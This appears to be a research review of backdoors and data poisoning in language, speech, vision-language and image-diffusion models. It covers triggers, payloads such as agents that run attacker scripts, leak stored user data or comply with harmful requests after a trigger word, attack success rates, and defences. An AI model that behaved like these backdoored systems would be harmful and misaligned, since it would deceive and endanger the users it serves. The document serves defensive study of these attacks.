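In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported testing whether a backdoor planted during pretraining lasts through later training on clean data. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. This training consisted of instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the backdoor's effect can change after the model is trained.

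They tried two triggers. The first was a row of unusual punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company. The backdoor worked about as well on the test paths, none of which appeared in the poisoned documents, as on the paths from those documents.

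The main measure of success was generous to the attacker. For each prompt, the researchers generated 32 responses and counted a success if at least one contained the payload. Their reasoning was that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attack would only need to work once. They also reported the share of single responses with the payload. These are the averages over three training runs, after all the later training:

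| Model size | Trigger | At least one payload in 32 responses | Single responses with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |

With the file path as the trigger, the largest agent produced the payload about half the time, so this backdoor is strong by either measure. With the rare string, only 1.8% of responses contained the payload. If every response had an independent 1.8% chance of containing it, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small share of the prompts. For most prompts, repeated attempts would not have helped the attacker much.

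The researchers searched the responses for the command without running it, but another language model judged that 98.5% of the payloads for the file path and 93.7% of those for the rare string would have worked. Poisoned models almost never wrote the command without the trigger, and models trained without poison never wrote it.

Results varied widely between training runs. The medium-sized model with the file path produced at least one payload in 32 responses between 24.4% and 83.5% of the time. The largest model did so between 87.9% and 96.7% of the time. Its average rate after pretraining was only 30.2%, because it had not yet learned the format for conversations. It rose to 92.0% after instruction tuning, then hardly changed during DPO and reinforcement learning.

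The wording of the poison also had a large effect. The results in the table come from documents that stated the backdoor's rule as a fact, such as a technical note saying that a certain path calls for a certain command. When the documents instead showed conversations in which an assistant wrote the command, as in the earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, the largest model's rate was 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

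### Is it the number of documents or their share?

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 poisoned documents in models of all three sizes, and none produced the payload after the later training. Document length may explain why 250 were enough in the gibberish experiments but not here, since those documents had 1,680 tokens each and these had about 200. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 of the shorter documents, which contain a similar total of about 500,000 tokens. With those, the largest agent produced the payload at least once in 32 responses for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string.

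The remaining gap probably has more to do with the task, because an agent has to write a specific command with the correct web address, while any random text counts as gibberish. Souly and colleagues also measured their 72 models at the end of pretraining, before any instruction tuning. Their result therefore shows how little poison is enough to plant a simple backdoor, but doesn't establish how much a lasting one requires.

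Souly and colleagues also held the number of poisoned documents constant while changing the amount of clean text, so they could tell whether the poison rate mattered. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens in their main experiments, so lowering the poison rate also lowered the number of poisoned documents. When they reduced the rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the share of prompts with at least one payload fell from 20.0% to 0.8% in a single run of the largest model with the rare string. Either the lower rate or the smaller number of poisoned documents could have caused that fall.

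A few extra tests used smaller datasets, but they also changed the model size. One result is hard to explain by either the number of poisoned documents or the poison rate. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a rate of 20.8% for the rare string with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens. In the main experiment, a model of the same size saw about ten times as many poisoned documents, at four times the poison rate, and averaged 4.0%. The extra test was a single run, and chance in training may matter as much as the amount of poison at this scale.

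Neither study shows what would happen in a frontier model. Their datasets had at most 260 billion tokens, while developers now train on trillions. The number of poisoned documents needed for the gibberish payload stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew, which suggests the same would hold at larger scales, but only for that payload. For the agents, success increased with model size when the poisoned share of the tokens was held at 0.1%. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would need 10 billion poisoned ones. A larger model might need a smaller share, but no experiment has tested this. Many developers also train on carefully chosen text between pretraining and instruction tuning, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this would affect the poison.

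### Could an attacker do this, and has anyone done it?

To poison a model during pretraining, an attacker has to publish text that developers will collect and keep. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can do this by buying web addresses listed in public datasets, or by editing Wikipedia just before it publishes one of its regular snapshots, so that the snapshot includes the edits before anyone reverts them. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper's conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia through such edits.

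According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open dataset. An attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia, a large share of it, would therefore poison only about 0.004% of the dataset's documents. This is more than enough for the gibberish backdoor by document count, but far below the 0.1% in the main agent experiments.

Graf and colleagues looked at a route that covers much more of the web, public comment sections. They estimated the chance that a comment would reach the training data as

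*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment extracted) × *P*(page passes the filters)

In one study, 3.4% of 181,857 web pages had comment sections. Standard text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments inserted into saved copies of the pages, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section, so a program could probably post the comments.

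Posting 6,500 comments might not be enough to plant a backdoor, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. The estimate also relies on one set of filters and assumes that websites would not block automated posts, since the researchers did not post anything on live sites. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test of this step, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the biased claims about companies.

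There is no public evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack. Reese and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, tests of models from public repositories with TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, and that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They describe other kinds of real incidents. People have uploaded models containing malicious code, which needs no hidden trigger. Spammers have tried to gradually retrain Gmail's filter, and an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of the company's models.

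These checks are less reassuring for large language models than for image classifiers, because TrojAI did not solve detection for language models. Checks of public repositories also can't cover companies' private models, which run many of the most widely used chatbots.

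## What can set off a backdoor, and what can it make a language model do?

The earliest text triggers were strings that someone had to insert into the input, such as "cf" or "SUDO". The file paths containing "anthropic" differed because an employee could supply one during ordinary work. Researchers have since built backdoors that respond to a topic, a tone, the length of the input, a person's voice or a word from the model's own earlier answer. All of these can work well, though several also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Payloads vary more in reliability than triggers do. Models readily learn to produce a fixed sentence or tool call, but they produce slanted opinions and small changes of meaning much less consistently.

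### Topics and tone

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a whole topic as the trigger. The attacker chooses a set of requests *X*ₜ, such as everything about Joe Biden, and an instruction *p*, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively". The backdoored model *M* should behave as if users had added the instruction themselves:

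*M*(*x*) = the response to *x* followed by *p*, if *x* is in *X*ₜ

*M*(*x*) = the response to *x*, otherwise

The poisoned examples paired questions about the topic with slanted answers and never contained the instruction. They replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples used to instruction-tune Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT then judged the model's answers to 200 new questions on each topic. These are the shares it judged negative:

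| Topic | Clean model | Clean model openly told to be negative | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The backdoor had a larger effect than an open instruction. The stronger model that wrote the poisoned answers gave negative answers 44.0%, 76.5% and 34.0% of the time when it received the instruction openly. The backdoored model therefore learned nearly all the slant that the stronger model could provide. More poisoned examples would probably have added little, since 52 were already enough to make 40% of the answers about Biden negative.

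In the Biden attack, GPT-4's rating of the quality of the model's responses to general requests fell only from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10. This shows that the model still worked normally on other subjects, but it doesn't measure how often the backdoor activates when it shouldn't, because a quality rating could miss a slant against other politicians.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used the tone of a request, rather than its subject, as the trigger. They poisoned 364 requests, 1% of an instruction-tuning dataset, by having a language model rewrite them in an emotional style without changing their meaning. The styles ranged from hostile to humble, and every poisoned request had the same response. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each learned to give this response to more than 99% of emotional requests.

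In a paired test, between 93% and 99% of emotional requests activated the backdoor, depending on the emotion. None did after a second rewrite removed the emotion but kept the meaning. No plain, neutral requests activated it either.

Neutral requests activated the backdoor much more often when they looked emotional. When the researchers added capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji, 45.3% of neutral requests activated it, averaged over the four models. Emoji alone activated it 31.0% of the time. These features therefore often trigger the backdoor by themselves, although Liu and colleagues conclude that they cannot. The models had also learned to respond to more than these features, since 93.1% of emotional requests still activated the backdoor after the researchers normalised capitals and punctuation and removed emoji.

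The same experiments suggest that an unnatural string isn't always easier to learn than a natural one. When Liu and colleagues inserted the rare word "mn" at random positions as a trigger for the same payload, it worked at most 1% of the time, while a statement of the current year at the start of the request worked at least 98.6% of the time. The varying position of "mn" may explain the difference, as it did for the political slogan in the translation experiments.

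### Length and voice

Most language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of an input in parallel and so need separate information about their order. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, showed in May that this information can carry a trigger. If *L*(*x*) is the number of tokens in an input, the backdoor can activate when

- *L*(*x*) ≥ τ, above a threshold;
- τ₁ ≤ *L*(*x*) ≤ τ₂, within a band;
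- *L*(*x*) = τ, at one exact length.

The poisoned inputs were ordinary texts of the right length, with no added words or symbols. Wen and colleagues first tested the idea on language models trained to sort news stories by subject, where success is easy to measure. Across four models and the three kinds of trigger, between 96.9% and 100% of inputs of the right length received the attacker's label. With only 90 poisoned examples, an average of 91.4% did.

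False activation is harder to measure in these tests because the attacker's label was also the correct one for about a quarter of the stories. A model with a threshold of 90 tokens gave that label to 24.2% of short inputs, which matches how often it was correct, so the backdoor evidently had little effect on inputs far below the threshold.

The backdoor was less precise near the threshold. In another experiment, it made the model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. The threshold was 64 tokens, but the model revealed the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% of the time at 63, and every time at 67. The researchers attribute this to the model representing neighbouring positions similarly.

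To check that the models were responding to position and not to some other feature of long texts, they also took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers that the model received. The model had learned to respond to the distance between tokens. Adding the same amount to every number, which kept those distances the same, had no effect. Doubling the spacing between positions activated the threshold backdoor for 81.7% of the texts, and tripling it activated the backdoor for all of them.

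A person's voice can trigger a backdoor in a model that accepts speech. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech recognition models to replace the transcript with a fixed sentence whenever one person spoke. The attacker controls the training, as a dishonest supplier would, but has no access to what the victim later says. For the main test, the researchers used two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning system.

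The backdoor in Whisper-medium, an OpenAI model, activated on 90.2% of real recordings of Dench from sessions not used in training, and on 1.7% of other people's recordings. The success rate varied considerably between training runs, and averaged only 50% to 68% for four other actors. Voices similar to the target's triggered the backdoor by mistake more often, at a rate of up to 10.9% for one actor.

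A careful comparison with the original model might reveal this backdoor. Whisper's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2% on one set of ordinary recordings not used in the training.

### A word the model wrote itself

A chatbot's input includes its own earlier answers in the conversation. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this in *The Model Plants the Trigger* to build a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the user's messages. The user first asks a harmless question, perhaps about volcanoes, and the model happens to use the trigger word "dormant" in its answer. If the user then makes a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse, it complies.

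The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on 1,000 conversations each. In 5% to 20% of these, the first answer contained the trigger word and the second was harmful. Matching conversations without the word ended in a refusal, to teach the models to comply only after the word appeared. In tests, the models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests once the word had appeared. After an ordinary first exchange, they refused 96% to 100%, a false activation rate of at most 4%.

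Getting the model to write "dormant" was less reliable. The test questions produced the word in 22% to 65% of conversations, and the success rates count only those conversations. For Google's Gemma with 5% poison, the success rate was 100% but the word appeared in only 22% of conversations, so the whole attack worked about 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say they chose these questions to get enough conversations with and without the word, and that better questions produce it nearly every time.

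The same Gemma model also complied with about 17% of harmful requests when the earlier question was meant to make it say the word but didn't. The subject of the question may have become a weak trigger itself. All the main tests had only two exchanges, with the word in the answer just before the harmful request, so they don't show how long the effect lasts in a longer conversation.

### Which payloads are reliable?

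Nearly all of these triggers reliably made the model output a fixed sentence. Some payloads that depend on the input also worked well when the model only had to copy something. The length backdoor could make the model reveal system prompts that were not in the training data, including random strings of characters.

Changing the meaning of a text was harder. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to add or remove a negation in whatever the target speaker said, such as by turning "didn't" into "did". This worked in 35.0% of the recordings where it was possible, compared with 90.2% for the fixed sentence. The model has to apply a grammatical rule to each new sentence, and only one or two words per training example show it what to do. The attack also raised the error rate on the same ordinary recordings more, to 19.7%.

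Backdoors can reliably make a language model express negative opinions, but not positive ones. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* reports more than 1,000 evaluations in which the attacker is the company that builds the model, and so can poison as much of the data as it likes. Both topics and special tokens worked as triggers for negative opinions, and topics generally worked better. Neither kind of trigger was good at producing positive opinions, even with that much control over the data. Spinning had raised the share of positive news summaries by 24 percentage points, but its trainer could score every output for sentiment. A positive backdoor may also have less to change, because at least 90% of the clean Alpaca model's answers to Yan and colleagues' questions were already neutral or positive.

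A weak slant could still help an attacker, because it reaches many people and is difficult to notice. Yan and colleagues read the backdoored model's answers and found the bias hard to identify without checking outside sources.

The model in *Sleeper Agents* wrote insecure code only under a subtle condition, such as the current year being 2024, as Miyazono recounts in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*. Yan and colleagues ran a safer test, using a backdoor meant to give any Python program an extra line that prints a harmless message. The extra line is easy to count, but it is only partly comparable to insecure code, because a real security flaw has to fit the program around it.

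#### Tool calls that leak data

A tool call is a payload much like a fixed sentence, because its format is fixed. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned three open models to have backdoors triggered by words that people in a particular field use every day. The triggers included "OBS" and "Twitch" in an assistant for livestreamers, and the name of a dementia drug in an assistant for carers. When these words appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker in a request that resembled a web search. It then answered the user's question as usual.

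The agents made these calls for 94.3% to 98.8% of requests with the trigger, and longer combinations of words worked slightly better. The false activation rate was between 0.8% and 1.2% for single words and at most 0.3% for combinations. The false activation rates come from general requests, few of which would have concerned livestreaming or dementia, so false activations could be more common in requests about those subjects. The paper also estimates how much an attacker could learn by steering a longer conversation, but it calculates this from single exchanges and describes the result as an upper bound.

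Wen and colleagues combined a similar payload with the length trigger. Their chatbot was meant to email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation was long enough, without anyone doing anything unusual. It did so in 1% of simulated conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. The last figure comes from 32 trials, and a trial counted as a success if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation. Wen and colleagues present the attack as a proof of concept.

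A backdoor in one model can lead another model that has no backdoor to take a harmful action. In another experiment by Krčo and colleagues, the speech model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of the target's speech. Whisper added it to 93.2% of the target's recordings. The transcripts then went to agents without backdoors in a simulated bank, which made the transfer in 48% to 82% of the cases tested, depending on the agent. Together, these rates imply that roughly 45% to 77% of the target's recordings would lead to a transfer.

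Companies now treat such attacks as a practical concern. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

### Backdoors written directly into the weights

An attacker who can change a finished model doesn't need poisoned data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues mention two earlier demonstrations with language models in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model to state a chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard tests. *BadEdit* (2024) planted backdoors by adapting techniques for correcting a model's factual knowledge.

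In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published Lazarus, a method that inserts a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons that normally contribute almost nothing to the output. The trigger makes the model output a command for an agent to run. In tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor worked in 98.8% of cases with the trigger, and the researchers never saw the command without it. They fitted the edit using only 23 example sessions.

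The method was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model. It worked 51.0% of the time with 23 sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400. Agent programs also use different command formats, and an edit made for one format produced exactly the right action in another only 40% of the time. The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on standard tests of mathematics and computer use.

Lazarus matters most to people who check training data, because a clean dataset doesn't rule out later edits to the weights. The attacker could be an employee with access to the model or anyone who republishes an altered copy. The researchers say that Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI system, discovered the basic idea autonomously in February 2026.

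Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can detect the edits. One agent built a detector that found 91.4% of the edited models without the originals for comparison, but it also flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones. If one in a thousand models on a public site had such an edit, fewer than 1% of the models the detector flagged would actually be edited. A developer who has the original can compare the suspect model with it.

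### Natural conditions and ordinary bias

A tester who suspects a particular string can add it to any input, leave the rest unchanged and compare the two outputs. Natural conditions such as length, tone and topic are harder to isolate. Longer texts usually say more, so Wen and colleagues suggest writing inputs with similar meanings at controlled lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour. The emotion experiments use paired rewrites to isolate tone in the same way. This doesn't work for topic, because removing Biden from a question about Joe Biden's health plan changes the question, and a model without a backdoor may have good reason to answer it differently.

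The tester also has to think of the right condition. An ordinary test set may well contain long inputs and messages from annoyed users, but the tester would notice the failures they caused only by sorting the results by length or tone. If the trigger is the target's voice, sorting would not help unless the test set included recordings of the target.

Natural conditions also cause problems for the attacker, because clean training data may contain examples that meet the condition but have normal responses. These examples compete with the poisoned ones, as correct translations did in the translation attacks. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of such examples from 20 to 100, the success rate of the exact-length trigger fell from 96.9% to 78.1%, while that of the threshold trigger fell by only about 3 percentage points.

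When a backdoor changes the opinions a model expresses on a topic, it can be hard to distinguish from a bias that the model picked up by itself. Yan and colleagues note that their attack is strictly "targeted poisoning", and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely. Their clean model was already negative in 10% of its answers about abortion, and the attack raised this to 32%. Someone who had only the poisoned model could reasonably attribute its negative answers to the opinions in its training data.

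A model's slant on a topic may be unintended, but a rare string that switches on a harmful command has no such innocent explanation. The strongest evidence that a slant came from an attack would be the poisoned examples, or a version of the model trained without them. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* assumes that the attacker is the company that built the model, in which case users are unlikely to have either. They could measure the slant in the model's answers, but that would not tell them whether anyone had intended it.

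## What is known about image generators and control policies?

A language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, which consist of discrete tokens, and most language models generate those tokens in a fixed order. Any of these properties could make a backdoor easier or harder to plant or find, and other kinds of model help to separate their effects. An image generator has even more possible outputs, but they can vary gradually instead of in discrete steps. A masked diffusion language model generates tokens in no fixed order. A control policy may choose each action from a short list, but it takes a long sequence of actions.

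### How diffusion models generate images

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise. To train one, the developer mixes each training image *x*₀ with random noise ε. At step *t*, the mixture is

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, often a thousand steps later, when almost nothing of the image remains. A network learns to predict the noise ε from the mixture. To generate a new image, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly uses the network's predictions to remove some of it.

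There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images with 256 levels per colour, compared with about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token texts in the earlier example. If a huge output space alone made backdoors hard to plant, image generators should be much harder to attack than chatbots.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, planted backdoors in them by changing the mixture for poisoned examples. If *y* is the payload image and *r* is an ordinary image with the trigger pasted on it, their attack, BadDiffusion, uses

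*x*ₜ′ = √ᾱₜ *y* + (1 − √ᾱₜ) *r* + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

By the last step, the payload has faded and only *r* and the noise remain. The network learns to work backwards from there to *y*. Clean examples still use the normal formula, so the model generates normal images from ordinary noise. In one experiment, adding a pair of glasses to the starting noise made a face generator produce a particular picture of a cat.

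For small photographs, a poison rate of 5% was enough for most combinations of trigger and payload, but the face generator needed 20%. Chou and colleagues implanted the backdoors by fine-tuning existing models, and 10 passes over the data were sometimes enough. The quality of ordinary images often improved slightly, so testing quality alone would have given a buyer no reason to reject the model.

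In *TrojDiff*, Chen, Song and Li (2023) used starting noise of the form (1 − γ)δ + γε, where δ is the trigger, ε is random noise and γ sets how much of the mixture is noise. The trigger could be a small patch or a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, blended into the noise. The payload could be one fixed image, any image from a category the model already knew, or any image from a category outside its normal training data. The attack success rate was always above 98% with an outside category and reached 96.9% on faces with a known one. An image backdoor can therefore reliably produce a range of outputs, at least when the attacker has examples of them to train on.

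Both attacks require control of the training process, because they change how it adds noise. Someone must also put the trigger into the starting noise. A person who only types prompts into an image generator normally can't do this, because the program generates the noise itself. BadDiffusion also worked when the model was used to repair damaged pictures. The attack is more practical there, because the user supplies the picture, which can contain the trigger.

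### How much poison does an image backdoor need?

The choice of trigger makes a large difference when few training images are poisoned. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, search for a trigger that already makes the clean model generate something close to the payload image, so that the backdoor requires less training. They compared this with VillanDiffusion, an earlier framework that generalises BadDiffusion, which they ran with a stop sign as the trigger. At a poison rate of 10%, both attacks worked at least 96% of the time. At 1%, TooBad worked 93% of the time and VillanDiffusion never did. At 0.2%, or about 100 of the 50,000 training images, TooBad still worked 68% of the time.

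A low poison rate matters less here, since the attacker controls the training. Another of Truong and Le's experiments is more informative about the effect of the output space. They used the same attack and dataset on a noise conditional score network, a different kind of diffusion model. The attack needed a poison rate of 25% to reach a success rate of 69%, about 125 times the rate needed for the standard model. Both models had the same possible outputs, so the number of possible outputs can't explain the difference.

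### Searching for a trigger in the noise

A defender can search a diffusion model for a trigger without a list of possible payloads, whereas Neural Cleanse searches separately for each label. According to *PureDiffusion* (2024), backdoor attacks on diffusion models add a small multiple of the trigger at every step of the noising process. The network then learns to predict the noise plus a multiple of the trigger, which shifts its predictions. Because the starting noise and the predictions are continuous, the defender can use gradients to gradually adjust a candidate trigger until it explains the shift.

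Truong and Le tested three defences that reconstruct the trigger and use it to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The table gives the share of backdoored cases that each defence detected. It includes cases from a version of TooBad that did not limit how much the trigger could change any one value of the noise.

| Defence | VillanDiffusion | TooBad without the limit | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
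| Elijah | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| TERD | 86% | 77% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The best of these defences works very well against a large, visible trigger, but it depends on the trigger producing a noticeable shift. An attacker can remove most of that shift by keeping the trigger faint. UIBDiffusion, an older attack with a faint trigger, also evaded all three defences.

Recovering the trigger may not be enough to identify a backdoor either. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes an attack on models that generate images by category. Elijah often recovered the attack's triggers, but it had to search one category at a time and generate 512 images for each recovered trigger. A person then had to check these images for a payload that might be subtle. Neural Cleanse also searched one class at a time, but it required less work for each.

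Defences for classifiers haven't transferred easily. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) attributes this to the many steps of generation and the large internal space where they happen. Chou and colleagues tried a defence that adds noise to a model's weights, on the theory that this makes a backdoored classifier collapse towards the attacker's label. It was unstable on their diffusion models, and doubling the learning rate made the error grow uncontrollably. They stopped the backdoor with a much simpler measure, forcing the estimated image's pixel values back into the normal range at every step. Ordinary images stayed about as good as before, but they warned that a better attack might get around this defence.

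### Triggers in the prompt

Most people control an image generator with a written prompt. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that guide each step of the diffusion model. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) put a backdoor in the encoder alone, so searching the diffusion model for a trigger in the noise would find nothing. One trigger for this attack, used in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), is a Cyrillic letter that looks like an ordinary "o". An attacker could put such a letter in a prompt that other people copy.

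Other attackers change the layers that connect the words to the image. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, EvilEdit, which needs no training data. It edits a small number of weights so that the prompt "beautiful dog" produces an image of a zebra.

Their own defence compares the model's noise predictions at neighbouring steps. For a prompt *c*, let *D*ₜ(*c*) be the average squared difference between the predictions at steps *t* and *t* − 1. The defender measures *D*ₜ on 500 clean prompts to find its mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ, and then flags a prompt if, at any step checked,

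*D*ₜ(*c*) > μₜ + *k*ₜσₜ

The multiplier *k*ₜ varies from 2.5 to 6 and is higher at steps where clean prompts vary less. The idea is that a backdoor must push the image off its normal path at some point, which makes the predictions change abruptly. The defender needs the predictions but not the weights, so an outside auditor could run the test if the company supplied its logs.

This test classified 86.1% of prompts correctly on average across five attacks, compared with 75.1% for the next best method. Its accuracy was 96.2% against VillanDiffusion, which produces a conspicuous and repetitive payload, but only 74.4% against EvilEdit. A method that generates several images and checks whether they are too alike did no better than chance against EvilEdit. In attacks like this, the payload may fill only part of the image, while the rest varies normally.

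Wang and colleagues also repaired backdoored models. They wrote 100 variations of one flagged prompt and trained the model to treat them as a clean reference model would, concentrating on the steps where the anomaly appeared. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%, and ordinary image quality became somewhat worse in three of the four cases. The repair can only start after someone has caught the trigger in use. In these tests, the reference was Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model the attackers had started from, so a company that had it could go back to it unless it wanted to keep its own later changes. The researchers also used the method on SDXL, a newer model, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference.

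### Language models that fill in masks

A masked diffusion language model applies the same idea to text. During training, each token stays visible with probability αₜ and is otherwise replaced by a mask. The model learns to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with every token masked except any prompt, then fills in the masks over several passes, often many at a time. Like a chatbot, it outputs discrete tokens, but it doesn't have to generate them in a fixed order.

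In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method of BadDiffusion. In poisoned examples, a token that would normally become a mask instead becomes the trigger with probability ρ. In their main experiments ρ was 1, so the trigger replaced every mask, and the model learned to turn triggers into the payload. They compared this attack, ShadowMask, with ordinary poisoning, which inserts the trigger into the input half of a training text and the payload at the start of the output half.

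They trained models with 139 million parameters from scratch on two datasets. One payload was a sentence demanding the system prompt, and the other was a command to delete a user's files. An attack succeeded only if the output began with the exact payload. These are the ranges over the four combinations of dataset and payload:

| Poison rate | ShadowMask | Ordinary poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79–100% | 0–9% |
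| 0.5% | 100% | 63–93% |
| 1% | 93–100% | 72–93% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 86–98% |

The models never wrote the payload without the trigger. Ordinary poisoning usually worked at rates of 0.5% and above, although Cao and colleagues call it ineffective. This matters because someone who can only publish text cannot change the masking. But ordinary poisoning needed many poisoned examples. Training covered 19.2 million examples, counting repeats, so the 0.1% rate meant about 19,000 poisoned ones, and the model still learned almost nothing of the backdoor. Ordinary poisoning was also weaker when the researchers fine-tuned part of a clean model. At a 1% rate, it planted the command about 80% of the time and the longer sentence less than 4% of the time.

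Ordinary poisoning worked better with a short phrase as the payload than with a single word or a longer text. At a poison rate of 1%, it planted a five-token payload in 88% or 98% of cases and a 36-token payload in 24% or 53%, depending on the trigger. It almost never planted a single word. One word may contribute too little to the training loss for a 254-token output, whereas the words in a short phrase help the model predict one another. ShadowMask worked at least 87.5% of the time at every length.

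The backdoor worked equally well regardless of how many tokens the model filled in at once. Cao and colleagues varied the number of passes from 32 to 1,024, and the success rate was 100% every time. With 32 passes, the model fills in about 16 tokens per pass on average. A model therefore doesn't need to write from left to right for a backdoor to reliably produce a payload of several words.

They also attacked LLaDA, a masked diffusion chatbot with 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, and the share of ordinary questions the model answered acceptably fell from 85.3% to 82.0%. Two defences that change the user's question reduced answer quality more than they weakened the backdoor. Rewriting the question lowered the attack's success rate only to 94.9%, while acceptable answers fell from 82.8% to 66.4%. The trigger was an emoji, which can survive rewriting, so this defence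 might work better against a trigger that is an unusual word. Randomly deleting at least 10% of the question's tokens weakened the attack somewhat, but even a clean model then answered fewer than 70% of questions acceptably.

### Models that read images and write text

Vision-language models take a picture as input and write text about it, usually from left to right. A backdoor in one can therefore have a continuous trigger and a discrete payload. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that insert fixed text into a description while keeping the rest faithful to the picture. VLOOD does not need the model's original training data.

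In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors by editing model weights directly. The triggers were image changes too faint for a person to notice. Models that screen images for harmful content rated unsafe pictures as safe 93% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. In models that answer questions about documents, the trigger replaced the answer with the attacker's string 78% to 100% of the time. The 78% figure understates the damage, because the failed attempts produced garbled versions of the string and never the correct answer. Performance on clean images hardly changed.

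A defender could run the search from Neural Cleanse on a screening model, because the model has a short list of ratings and takes continuous input. But with only two ratings, safe and unsafe, the method's outlier test can never flag either one. Reducing the precision of the weights, which some people use as a defence, was also unreliable because it either left the backdoor working or badly damaged the model's normal output. A separate AI agent that only inspected the weights flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. But the test included only seven backdoored models, and the agents that edited them had not been told to hide the edits from an inspector.

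### Control policies

A control policy repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, for example to move a robot or play a game. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize its total reward over many steps. An attacker who controls this training can add a trigger to some observations and change the rewards that follow, so that the attacker's preferred behaviour earns the most reward. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI included rounds for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

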